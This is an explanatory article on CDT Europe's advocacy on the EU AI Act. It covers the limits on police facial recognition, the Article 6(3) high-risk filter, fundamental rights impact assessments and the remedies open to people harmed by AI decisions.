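# CDT Europe's Advocacy and Commentary on the EU AI Act

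## What CDT Europe is and how the AI Act works

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans some uses of AI, sets strict requirements for others, such as screening job applicants, and has separate rules for the large models behind chatbots. CDT Europe is the Brussels office of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil society group that works on human rights in technology law. It lobbied the EU institutions while they negotiated the Act between 2021 and 2024, and has continued to lobby them as they implement it. Its demands focus on the people AI is used on. It has asked for tighter limits on facial recognition, checks on how a system affects people's rights before anyone uses it, ways to challenge a system's decisions, and more attention to rights in the code of practice for general-purpose models.

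### The organisation

CDT has its headquarters in Washington. *Advancing Democratic Values in a Digital World*, a one-page profile of its EU work from October 2020, listed AI as the first policy area and spoke of bringing its benefits to fields such as healthcare and energy "while respecting fundamental rights". In EU law, fundamental rights are those in the EU's Charter, including privacy, non-discrimination and a fair trial. By February 2025, when CDT Europe issued a newer profile, the office had three programmes: one on online expression, one on surveillance and security, and one called Equity & Data. Equity & Data covers most of the AI Act. It wants developers and users of AI to assess and document harms to human rights, and it wants explanations and remedies for people affected by automated processes.

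CDT Europe is an international non-profit under Belgian law with its own board, and 2020 was its first full year of operation. According to its *Europe Office* page, it accepts no donations from private companies, which matters because it comments on rules for companies such as Google and OpenAI. The most recent funders listed are the Open Society Foundations, Civitates, the European AI & Society Fund, the Omidyar Network and the Mozilla Foundation, all of them foundations or philanthropic funds. That list dates from 2022, midway through the negotiations on the Act, so it may not reflect the office's current funding.

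Iverna McGowan directed the office during the negotiations, and Asha Allen later took over. Laura Lazaro Cabrera, a lawyer who runs the Equity & Data programme, has led much of the work on the Act since 2024 and is now also deputy director.

### How it tries to influence the law

Much of CDT Europe's output is informational. The monthly *CDT Europe's AI Bulletin* follows the Act for people who cannot read every draft. The July 2023 issue (Ceraulo and Reis, 2023) compared the Council's and Parliament's versions of the text as the two began to negotiate, and the June 2026 issue (Duprat-Macabies, 2026) reported that the Commission had finally set up the Act's oversight bodies. Longer explainers go through the law provision by provision. The first, in *A Series on the EU AI Act* (Lazaro Cabrera and McGowan, 2024), came out on 13 March 2024, the day Parliament approved the text.

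The office argues for specific wording in its consultation responses. In December 2024, CDT (2024) commented on the first draft of the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers of general-purpose models can use to show that they comply with the Act. In 2026 the office responded to the Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*, it asked for clearer interpretations and warned that several of the draft's examples could lead authorities to apply the law inconsistently. CDT Europe (2021) also responded to a consultation by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, a month after the Commission proposed the Act. The Council was planning its own legal framework for AI.

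On 22 September 2025, CDT also held a roundtable in Brussels on putting the Act into practice. Civil society groups met officials from the EU institutions, human rights bodies (including FRA, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights) and the organisations that write technical standards. The standard-setters are an important audience because companies can use such standards to show that a high-risk system complies with the Act.

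CDT Europe has a seat on the Advisory Forum, which Article 67 of the Act creates to give the Commission and national governments outside advice on the law. In April 2026 it joined Access Now, Amnesty International, the consumer organisation BEUC and many others in protesting how long the Commission was taking to set up the Forum and how little it disclosed. Statewatch published their protest as *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*. On 1 June the Commission named 174 members from more than 700 applicants, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum*. The letter may have sped up the appointments, but the Commission had to appoint a Forum anyway.

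In November the Advisory Forum's members elected Lazaro Cabrera as one of two co-chairs for the next two years. She represents the non-commercial side, and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese analytics company Starkdata represents the commercial side, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. This is the most prominent official post that anyone at CDT Europe holds under the Act, but it carries limited power. The Forum only advises, and just 36 of its 174 members come from registered non-profits, by the count in ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum*.

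### From proposal to law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The Council, which represents national governments, settled its position in December 2022, and the elected Parliament did so in June 2023. Parliament and the Council then negotiated a single text in trilogues, closed meetings in which the Commission also takes part, and reached a political deal in December 2023. Parliament approved the result in March 2024 and the Council in May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its parts apply in stages, and the AI Omnibus, an amending law that Parliament adopted in June 2026, postponed the high-risk rules.

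CDT Europe initially argued that the Commission had sorted risks badly. According to Lazaro Cabrera and McGowan's later summary of its submission, CDT Europe thought the proposal judged AI systems inconsistently, sometimes by their context, sometimes by their technology and sometimes by their effect on human rights. It wanted a law that started from people's rights.

That position was more critical than the one CDT took before the Act was proposed. In its June 2020 response to the Commission's White Paper on AI, the policy document that preceded the Act, CDT (2020) called setting priorities by risk "an efficient way to govern public intervention" and asked for a more nuanced way of assessing risk. By July 2023, Ceraulo and Reis wrote that the office had "consistently cautioned against the limitations of a risk-based approach". Under a risk-based law, duties depend on a system's category,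 so a person harmed by a system in a low-risk category gets little protection from the Act. If the law started from rights instead, the harm itself would trigger protection, whatever the system's category. The Commission argues that most AI systems pose little or no risk and that rules should concentrate on the rest.

Some critics think even the risk-based version is too demanding. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects to "excessive demand on high-risk AI systems" and considers the AI Omnibus mostly cosmetic and a way to gain time.

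A less prominent dispute concerned the definition of AI, which determines what software the Act covers. The Commission's proposal listed techniques in an annex that the Commission could update. The Council narrowed the definition to machine learning and to systems built on logic or coded knowledge, while Parliament covered any machine-based system that works with some autonomy. Spain, which chaired the Council's side of the talks, thought Parliament's wording was too broad. CDT Europe disliked both versions because it thought their vague language could open "dangerous loopholes". The final definition, in Article 3, draws on both and covers machine-based systems with varying levels of autonomy that infer from their input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

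### What the Act regulates

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The Act bans practices that pose an unacceptable risk and leaves the large group of minimal-risk systems almost unregulated. It has separate rules for general-purpose models.

**Prohibited practices.** The 2024 text bans eight practices, which Lazaro Cabrera and McGowan divide by what makes them illegal. For three of them it is the effect on people:

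- manipulating someone into a harmful decision
- exploiting a vulnerability such as age or disability
- "social scoring", which means rating people by their behaviour or character and then treating them worse for it in unjustified ways

The other five are illegal because of what the system does:

- predicting from a personal profile alone that someone will commit a crime
- scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases
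- reading emotions at work or in education
- inferring traits such as religion or sexual orientation from the body
- identifying people in public spaces in real time for law enforcement

Lazaro Cabrera and McGowan found weaknesses in both kinds of ban. Two of the effect-based bans require a risk of significant harm and the third requires unfavourable treatment, but the Act defines neither term. Several of the other bans have exceptions. For example, employers may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons, and police may use real-time identification to look for victims or for suspects in serious crimes. Lazaro Cabrera and McGowan doubted that "prohibition" was always the right word. The AI Omnibus has since added a ninth ban, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, such as "nudification" apps.

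An AI system can be **high-risk** under the Act in two ways. It is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that must pass a conformity assessment (a check against safety and technical requirements) under the product laws in Annex I. Robot-assisted surgery is a typical case. A system can also be high-risk because of its use, and Annex III lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts and democratic processes.

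A system on that second list is not always high-risk. Under the Article 6(3) filter, a provider may decide that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares work for a human. The filter does not apply to systems that profile people, meaning they automatically process personal data to evaluate someone's behaviour, interests or other traits. A program that only converts CVs into a common format could plausibly qualify, but one that ranks applicants by their predicted performance could not. The provider must document its assessment, and authorities can re-examine the system if they have reason to think the provider got it wrong.

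Duties then depend on a company's role. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its own work. If a bank buys credit-scoring software, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Most of the work falls on providers, who must manage risks, control data quality, write technical documentation, design for human oversight, and take the system through the conformity assessment. Deployers must monitor the system, keep its logs, and tell people that they are subject to it. Some must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, a written study of how the system may affect people's rights. Importers and distributors must check that the provider has met its obligations.

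Article 50 sets transparency duties for AI that could mislead people about what they are seeing or whom they are talking to. The law firm King & Spalding's *EU UK AI Round-up* (2025) describes Article 50's focus as generative AI, interactive AI and deepfakes. Chatbot providers must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, and providers of image or text generators must mark the output in a form that software can detect. About 190 organisations signed a voluntary code on such marking before the duties took effect, according to the European Commission's *AI advisory forum* page.

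A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act distinguishes models from the systems that contain them. For example, ChatGPT is a system, and a GPT model is one of its components. Only providers have GPAI duties, which are lighter than the duties for high-risk systems. A provider must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation and information duties.

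The exemption does not cover the most capable models, which carry what the Act calls systemic risk. The law presumes this risk when a model's training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic steps of computer arithmetic. A provider whose model exceeds this threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks but can contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate models by other criteria, such as their number of users. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks, track serious incidents and protect the models against attack.

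### Who enforces it

| Part of the Act | Main enforcer | Applies from | Highest fine for companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | National authorities | February 2025 (ninth ban: December 2026) | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| High-risk systems | National authorities | In stages from December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| Transparency duties | National authorities | August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
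| GPAI models | European Commission, through its AI Office | August 2025 (fines from August 2026) | €15 million or 3% |

The national enforcers are market surveillance authorities, a type of body taken from product-safety law. They can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system. They can also do this for systems outside the high-risk category that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, which partly addresses CDT Europe's concern about harms that fall between categories. Each member state largely chooses its own authorities, so Lazaro Cabrera and McGowan expected expertise and approach to differ between countries. For police use of high-risk systems, however, the Act prescribes what kind of authority must be in charge.

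The Commission is the only enforcer of the AI Act's rules for GPAI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission requested more information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. It asked how many had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what each company had changed in response.

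## Limits on facial recognition and other biometric surveillance

Remote biometric identification (RBI) means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. A typical example is a police camera that checks passing faces against a list of wanted people. The Commission's 2021 proposal banned police from using RBI in "real time" in publicly accessible places, with some exceptions, but did not ban them from recording people there and identifying them later. CDT Europe disagreed with this boundary between banned and permitted uses.

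### The 2023 briefing

CDT Europe's *The Human Rights Risks of Facial Recognition AI Tech in Policing* (2023) called the distinction between real-time and later identification "arbitrary". Police could film a protest, store the faces and identify everyone afterwards, without suspecting any of them of a crime. The paper also found no good reason for the proposal to protect people only in public places, leaving out homes and offices.

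The office wanted the law to distinguish untargeted from targeted scanning instead. In untargeted scanning, police use software to check every face in live or recorded video against a watchlist or database. In targeted scanning, a person selects one individual, and the software searches a database for that face. The briefing gives the example of an officer who photographs a suspect in the street and submits the picture for matching. The result may come back almost immediately, but the software has examined only the suspect's face rather than a whole crowd.

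There is some case for treating live and later biometric identification differently. Live identification lets police stop someone on the spot, with little time to notice a false match, while a later search leaves time for checks and for review by a judge. But searching a whole crowd later still isn't safe, because someone deciding whether to join a protest may fear a fine next week as much as an arrest on the day.

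CDT Europe wanted a ban on untargeted scanning by police. For targeted searches, CDT's general position was a moratorium until robust safeguards existed. The safeguards CDT Europe proposed would require a court to approve each search beforehand, after police showed good reason to believe the person sought had committed a serious crime. A match could never be the only basis for an arrest. Defendants would learn that police had used the technology, and would see the reference photo, any changes to it, the system's settings and the other matches it returned.

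The paper's formal recommendations to members of the European Parliament (MEPs) included a ban on untargeted real-time identification in public places, but not an explicit ban on searching stored footage of crowds. This is odd because the paper calls the distinction between real-time and later identification arbitrary, although the negotiations at that point were mostly about real-time use.

The briefing based part of its case on error and bias. It cited a mistaken arrest after police used facial recognition at London's Notting Hill Carnival in 2017, and research in which some algorithms were 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and Black people than white men. CDT Europe also argued that even an unbiased system would reproduce existing disparities in whom police choose to watch, so its case did not depend only on figures that go out of date as the technology improves.

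### What governments and Parliament wanted

The Commission had proposed three exceptions to its ban: finding victims of crime, preventing imminent threats such as terrorist attacks, and locating people suspected of certain crimes. Those crimes had to carry at least three years in prison, according to Bird & Bird's *Biometrics under the EU AI Act*. The Council added threats to critical infrastructure and to people's health, and allowed live identification for any offence carrying a sentence of at least five years, Ceraulo and Reis reported. It also excluded border areas from the definition of "publicly accessible spaces", so the ban would not apply there. Parliament voted to ban real-time use in public spaces entirely and to restrict later identification.

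| | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification by police in public | Banned, with wide exceptions | Banned | Banned, with three exceptions |
| Crimes that can justify it | Include any offence carrying at least five years | None | Listed offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
| Later identification | Not banned | Banned, with exceptions tied to a judge's approval and serious crime | Allowed under high-risk rules |

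CDT Europe sided with Parliament and urged the Council to accept a ban on untargeted facial recognition by police and migration authorities, along with a moratorium on targeted use by police.

Governments defended the exceptions as tools against serious crime. When Sweden's government proposed its own law on live facial recognition, it argued that "the police must have access to effective tools" to push back gang crime (Reuters, *Swedish government proposes bill to allow police to use AI face-recognition*, 2025). Gang shootings in Sweden had killed 23 bystanders in three years, according to Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition*. In January 2026, 23 member states backed an Irish-led letter saying that the Commission's guidelines on the Act should not undermine law enforcement (Bertuzzi, *EU countries press for law enforcement considerations in AI law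 guidelines*, 2026).

The briefing does not address the governments' valid point that a targeted search can tell police who someone is, but not where a wanted person is right now. If a kidnapper takes a child through a railway station, CDT Europe's ban would stop police from using live facial recognition on the station's cameras to find the child. But the cameras would have to check every traveller's face, and police could later use the same equipment for something else.

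By November 2023, Parliament was considering allowing limited real-time use of remote biometric identification in exchange for concessions elsewhere, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*. The final Act reflects a similar trade-off.

### The final ban and its exceptions

Article 5(1)(h) bans police from using real-time RBI in publicly accessible spaces unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

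- finding missing people or specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- locating or identifying a suspect in a crime that is on the list in Annex II and for which national law sets a maximum sentence of at least four years

These exceptions do not by themselves give police any powers. A country must first pass a law that allows live identification, and it may choose stricter rules. Under Article 5, *Prohibited AI Practices*, police must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and get approval for each use from a court or an independent administrative authority. In urgent cases they may start first and request approval within 24 hours, but if the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data. They must notify two regulators of every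 use. A match alone cannot justify a decision that harms someone's legal position, such as an arrest.

Several of these conditions resemble the safeguards in CDT Europe's briefing. But CDT Europe proposed those safeguards for targeted searches, while the Act applies its conditions to scanning that CDT Europe wanted to ban outright. The Act also uses "targeted" differently, allowing live identification only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual". Lazaro Cabrera (2024), in *Privacy and Surveillance*, objected that the cameras still scan everyone's face to find that individual.

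When Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, Lazaro Cabrera called it "a mixed bag" for human rights. She said it put privacy and other rights in the foreground but had too many exemptions, especially for people in vulnerable situations, such as at borders. CDT's *The EU's AI Act Is Finalized; a Mixed Bag for Human Rights* warned that the facial recognition exceptions threatened to "swallow the rule" and allow widespread scanning on Europe's streets.

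CDT Europe had used nearly the same phrase about the Commission's draft in 2023, but it fits the final text less well because the crimes are on a closed list and the sentence threshold is higher than in the draft. Lazaro Cabrera pointed out that the serious-crime exception does not require a verifiable link to an ongoing investigation. This is a weakness, but the approving authority must still see "objective evidence or clear indications" that the scan is necessary. National laws also still differ. Spain and Germany, for example, have made international crimes such as war crimes offences under their own law, but Italy has not. Verfassungsblog uses such differences to explain how the same live scan could be legal in one country and banned in another.

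The ban's larger gaps are the places and uses it does not cover at all. It does not apply at border crossings or in prisons, because the Act does not count them as publicly accessible. It also does not apply to companies that use facial recognition on their own behalf to detect crime, although the high-risk rules cover them, or to identification that is not done in real time.

### Later identification

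Article 26(10) covers "post" identification, in which police compare faces only after a significant delay. Police may not use it in an untargeted way. They need approval, either beforehand or within 48 hours, to search for a particular suspect or convicted person. They do not need approval for the first identification of a possible suspect if they rely on "objective and verifiable facts" linked to the offence. Lazaro Cabrera noted that this can be any offence, however minor, and that police must keep records and report annually but do not have to notify regulators of each search. The German liberal MEP Svenja Hahn complained that the gap in court approval was not in the political deal of December 2023, according to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an 'attack on civil rights'*.

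In CDT Europe's first example, police film a protest and store the images. If they run the faces through a database during the march, the ban applies unless one of the three exceptions does. If they wait until the next day, Article 26(10) governs the search instead. They still may not identify the whole crowd just to find out who came, but they may look for someone who committed a minor offence during the march, perhaps without asking a judge. The crowd's protection becomes much weaker if a government makes attendance itself an offence.

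In CDT Europe's other example, an officer photographs one suspect. If the officer takes the picture from a distance, without the suspect's involvement, and gets a match within seconds, the search could count as real-time RBI, which is illegal unless an exception applies. If the officer waits long enough, the looser rule applies, and the search may not need approval. The Act can therefore treat a quick search for one person more strictly than a slow search through footage of thousands. This is good evidence for CDT Europe's view that timing is a poor measure of the danger, even though the Act protects crowds more than the 2023 draft did.

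Article 26(10) does not apply yet because it is one of the postponed high-risk rules. Until it does, the limits on later identification come from other laws, mainly the EU's data protection rules for police, which allow biometric identification only where strictly necessary.

### National security and the other bans

The Act does not affect member states' powers over national security. This reflects the EU's founding treaty, which leaves national security to each country. Lazaro Cabrera worried about the overlap between national security and ordinary policing. A search for a terrorism suspect at a large public event could count as either, so police might avoid Article 5 by calling it national security. She also cited a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a national security purpose does not by itself free a government from EU law. Courts may therefore interpret the exemption more narrowly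 than its wording suggests. France led the push for the exemption, with support from countries including Italy, Hungary and Sweden, according to an investigation described in Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions*.

Article 5's other bans on biometric and police AI are also narrow. The ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and education but not police and border authorities, which Parliament had wanted to include. Police also do not have to tell people when they lawfully use emotion recognition to investigate crime. The ban on scraping faces covers only untargeted scraping.

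The ban on predicting crime from a profile alone also has an exception, which lets police use such software to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts about a crime. Lazaro Cabrera feared that the exception would also cover tools that courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, because their makers could say the tools only support a judge's decision.

Lazaro Cabrera's *Freedom of Expression* (2024) identifies a different problem with the bans on manipulation. Proving a breach would require showing that the system led a person to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and the system's effect is hard to separate from other influences. The paper also notes that police may use deepfakes in criminal investigations without disclosing them if a law authorises it.

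### Since the bans took effect

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later the Commission published guidelines on them, which Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* describes as non-binding. The guidelines close some of the loopholes CDT Europe described. Police cannot escape the ban by adding a minor delay, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, and two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The guidelines also call for a narrow reading of exclusions such as national security, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. CDT Europe does not appear to have published a response to them. Access Now, Amnesty International and other groups had campaigned beforehand for guidelines that would prevent mass biometric surveillance.

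Sweden has since used the exceptions. Since 1 July 2026, its police have been allowed to use live facial recognition to find certain victims, people about to commit a serious violent crime, and suspects or convicts in crimes that carry four years or more in prison. According to the Riksdag's *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*, they need a permit from a prosecutor or a court, whereas CDT Europe had wanted a judge to decide on all targeted searches. The law broadly follows the Act's exceptions, and so far it looks more like a limited power than one broad enough to undo the ban. The digital rights network EDRi would disagree. Its *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* argued that the Act could show governments how to legalise such surveillance. But without the Act, Sweden could have passed a law with fewer conditions.

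Hungary came closer to what CDT Europe had warned about. In March 2025 its parliament banned the Budapest Pride march, threatened participants with fines of 200,000 forint (about €500) and allowed police to identify them by facial recognition. The new rules extended police use of the technology from infractions punishable by detention to all infractions, even jaywalking, according to ECNL's *Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* (2025).

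Brando Benifei, an MEP who had steered the Act through Parliament, called the plan illegal. A Commission spokesperson was more cautious, saying its legality depended on whether police identified people in real time or afterwards (Zsiros, 2025, *Hungary's Gay Pride surveillance would breach the EU's AI Act*). ECNL and three other groups argued that the system counted as real-time even though it used still images, because police had a direct connection to the national face database and could identify marchers during the event. This reading is plausible, but police could easily avoid Article 5 by waiting until after the event to identify marchers, who would still face the same fine.

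Nearly 50 groups urged the Commission to act before the march in June 2025, according to EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary*. But national authorities enforce the bans, so a Hungarian body would be the first responsible for stopping the Hungarian police. Viktor Orbán, whose government had introduced the rules, lost the April 2026 election. In October, the new parliament voted by 139 to 51 to remove anti-LGBT provisions from a 2021 child protection law, as reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026). It is unclear whether the police have also lost the power to use facial recognition for minor offences.

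## High-risk rules, rights impact assessments and remedies

The Act allows many uses of AI that it treats as high-risk, including police searches of stored footage and, more ordinarily, hiring. Suppose a supermarket chain buys software that reads job applications and ranks applicants by how well it predicts they would perform, and a woman ranked near the bottom doesn't get an interview. How much the Act helps her depends on whether Annex III lists this use, whether the Article 6(3) filter takes the software out of the high-risk category, whether the chain must assess the effect on people's rights before using it, and what she can do afterwards.

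### The Article 6(3) filter

Annex III covers recruitment, selection, promotion, dismissal, the allocation of tasks and the monitoring of workers, so software used for these purposes is high-risk by default. Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, every listed system would have been high-risk. Ceraulo and Reis reported that under the Council's December 2022 version, a listed system was high-risk only if its output played a major role in the final decision and was not "purely accessory".

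The final Act's filter depends instead on whether the system poses a significant risk, including by "materially influencing" the outcome of a decision. A provider can use the filter for a system that performs a narrow procedural task, does preparatory work, improves the result of work a human has already completed, or detects patterns in earlier decisions or deviations from them.

The chain's ranking software stays high-risk because it profiles applicants. DOT Europe (2023), a lobby group for internet companies, asked negotiators to treat profiling as high-risk only where it has significant legal effects, but the final text has no such limit.

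CDT Europe mainly objects that the provider applies the test to its own product and has a commercial reason to find the product harmless. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2025), in *AI at Work*, call the filter one of the Act's key shortcomings and point out that when a provider uses it, most of the deployer's duties also cease to apply. Equinet and ENNHRI (2023), the European networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions, said that providers lack the necessary knowledge of fundamental rights.

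In late 2023 CDT Europe suggested that a provider should have to submit a fundamental rights impact assessment as proof that its system is not high-risk, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal*. Under the final Act, the provider only has to document its reasoning, show it to an authority on request and register the system in a public database. CDT Europe's proposal would have made the provider study the system's effects on people before it could claim the exemption.

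That would have made the filter harder to abuse, but a FRIA is poorly suited to this purpose. It examines how one organisation will use a system on particular people, which a provider with hundreds of customers may not know. Makers of harmless tools, such as a program that converts CVs into a common format, would also have had to write one, although the filter exists to spare them such work. Parliament's 2023 text required providers to notify a national authority, which then had three months to object. This lighter check would have met much of CDT Europe's concern with less work.

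### The 2026 draft guidelines

On 19 May 2026 the Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines for deciding which systems are high-risk (William Fry, *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, 2026). BSA (2025), which represents software companies, had already warned that vague definitions could cover low-risk tools, and wanted a system's intended purpose to remain the deciding factor. The law firm Osborne Clarke thought the draft took a broad view of which products need a conformity assessment, which would make substantially more systems high-risk (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026).

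CDT Europe mostly worried that the high-risk rules would be read too narrowly, although it also warned against overly broad readings. According to CADE, it asked the Commission to make clear that a system which materially influences decisions stays high-risk even if it seems to meet one of the filter's four conditions. For example, a program that picks out passages from each application for a recruiter to read is doing preparatory work, but if the recruiter reads nothing else, the program largely determines who gets an interview. A provider could argue that, under the wording of Article 6(3), a system needs to meet only one condition. CDT Europe's reading fits the purpose of the filter better, because the four conditions describe work that normally has little influence on the outcome.

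CDT Europe also criticised examples in the draft which suggested that human oversight could take a system out of the high-risk category. People who formally make a decision may rely too heavily on the software's recommendations, a tendency known as automation bias. Human oversight also can't show that a system is not high-risk, because the Act requires it for every high-risk system.

CDT Europe also opposed suggestions to leave systems that use linear or logistic regression out of Annex III. These are old statistical methods that combine weighted factors. A bank might use logistic regression to estimate an applicant's probability of default from their income, debts and missed payments. A refusal based on that estimate harms the applicant just as much as one based on a neural network's. There is some case for leaving these systems out, since anyone who has the weights can see how much each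 factor counted, but a rejected borrower usually doesn't have them.

On education, CDT Europe argued that AI for formative assessment should be classified as high-risk, just like AI for summative assessment. Teachers use formative assessment during a course to guide a pupil's learning, and summative assessment at the end to measure what the pupil has learned. Annex III supports this position because it covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, even when schools use the results to steer the learning process. The drawback is that many everyday practice apps could become high-risk.

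CDT Europe also wanted the guidelines to cover AI that administers tax credits when the credits affect access to social support. This is sensible because a family may receive the same help as a benefit in one country and as a tax credit in another. CDT Europe also asked for broader interpretations of the provisions on biometric categorisation and migration.

CDT Europe's last main request was for the Commission to specify when a deployer that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system takes on the provider's duties. For example, the supermarket chain would turn an ordinary chatbot into a recruitment system by using it to rank applicants.

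### Who must assess the impact on rights

The provider must identify the ranking software's risks to fundamental rights, but only for the product in general. According to EIPA's *Protecting Fundamental Rights in the Age of AI*, Parliament also wanted deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before using a high-risk system, together with any data protection assessment they already had to do. Article 27 is much narrower than Parliament's proposal.

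| | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Article 27 of the final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must do a FRIA | Deployers of high-risk systems, except those for critical infrastructure | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance |
| What it contains | Affected groups, effects on Charter rights, harm to marginalised or vulnerable people, and a plan to reduce the risks | How, how long and how often the deployer will use the system, affected groups, specific risks, human oversight, and what happens if harm occurs |
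| Who learns of it | The national authority and relevant stakeholders, with six weeks for outside bodies to comment (small and medium-sized firms exempt) | The market surveillance authority, which receives the results |
| If the deployer has no plan to reduce the risks | It may not use the system | No equivalent rule |

A city that uses AI to decide who receives welfare benefits must do a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) because it is a public body. It must also register its use of the system in the EU database, with a summary of the FRIA. SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, disproportionately targeted migrants and people on low incomes, and a court ruled it incompatible with the right to privacy, according to *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act*, a report for the Spanish consumer federation CECU. A city doing a FRIA would have to consider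 such effects before it starts using a system, but Article 27 doesn't explicitly oblige it to drop the system if the findings are bad.

A bank that uses AI for credit scoring must also do a FRIA, even though it is a private company, because Article 27 names this use. The assessment could reveal that the system penalises people with short or unusual financial histories. The bank must notify the market surveillance authority of the results but, unlike the city, does not have to publish a summary.

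A supermarket chain that uses hiring software normally doesn't have to do a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). It has a deployer's ordinary duties, such as telling applicants about the software, but it doesn't have to assess whom the software might harm. A private hospital using the same software might have to do a FRIA, because the Act's recitals count healthcare among public services. The duty therefore depends on the employer's line of business, even though a rejected applicant suffers the same harm in either case.

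Lazaro Cabrera and Maier call FRIAs "perhaps the most positive aspect" of the Act but regret that most private employers do not have to carry one out. Employers that must do so do not have to show their staff the full results. During the negotiations, Equinet and ENNHRI had asked lawmakers to keep private companies in scope. A civil society coalition wanted every public and private deployer to publish its FRIA and involve affected people, according to Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*.

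The main argument for the narrower rule is cost. A small shop that buys a hiring tool has little expertise in fundamental rights, and the provider has already assessed the product. This is a good reason to exempt small employers but not large ones, whose hiring software may reject thousands of people. Sirpa Rautio, director of the EU's rights agency, has argued that assessing these risks is also "good for business" because it gives companies legal certainty (FRA, 2025).

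A wider duty would not help much if companies treated FRIAs as a formality. CECU points out that data protection impact assessments, which EU data protection law already requires, are often minimal and are neither published nor open to public participation. CDT Europe was one of the organisations that helped draft or comment on a FRIA template led by the civil society group ECNL. The template requires people from several disciplines to work together and to justify in writing each decision about how serious a risk is and how to reduce it. The Act requires the Commission's AI Office to produce an official template, so the project could influence what deployers do.

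### What a harmed person can do

Article 86 entitles the rejected applicant to a clear and meaningful explanation from the supermarket chain of how the software contributed to its decision. She would lose this right if the software were not classified as high-risk. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already has rules on fully automated decisions, but Article 86 also covers decisions that a human makes with AI support. Article 85 lets her complain to a market surveillance authority if she thinks the provider or the chain has broken the Act. People whom the system has not affected can complain too.

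Lazaro Cabrera and Maier see several weaknesses in the right to an explanation. The Act does not make clear whether the employer must offer one or the applicant has to ask, and she may not realise that AI played a part. Employers may not understand the software well enough to explain it, and even a good explanation does not change the decision. According to MediaLaws' *The AI Act's Right to Explanation*, the legal scholars Edwards and Veale had also warned that such a right could burden the people using AI and create the impression that no other remedies are needed.

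The right to complain is even weaker. Article 85, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, requires authorities to take complaints into account in their market surveillance, but they do not have to investigate or reply to a particular complaint. In 2023 CDT Europe urged the Council to accept a complaint mechanism like Parliament's, which also let people challenge an authority's decision in court. The final Act includes the right to complain but not the right to go to court, so people have no way to make an authority act on a complaint.

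One argument for this design is that market surveillance authorities exist to get unsafe products off the market. If they had to resolve every individual dispute, they would have less time for faults that affect thousands of people. The Act also assumes that other EU laws already give people effective remedies. In *Europe Is Looking To Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them*, Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2026) reject this assumption on the basis of CDT Europe's research. They compare the other laws a person could use and find gaps in each.

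| Law | What it offers | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Legal action against organisations that misuse personal data and against regulators that fail to act | So many companies help build and run an AI system that responsibility is hard to establish |
| Equality law | The defendant must disprove discrimination once the claimant has made an initial case | The claimant needs evidence from an opaque system and bears the cost and risk of a lawsuit |
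| Consumer law | Organisations can sue on behalf of many people | Such cases are expensive and hard to fund |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence | Disclosure comes only after a lawsuit has begun, and countries can decide whether to compensate non-material harm |

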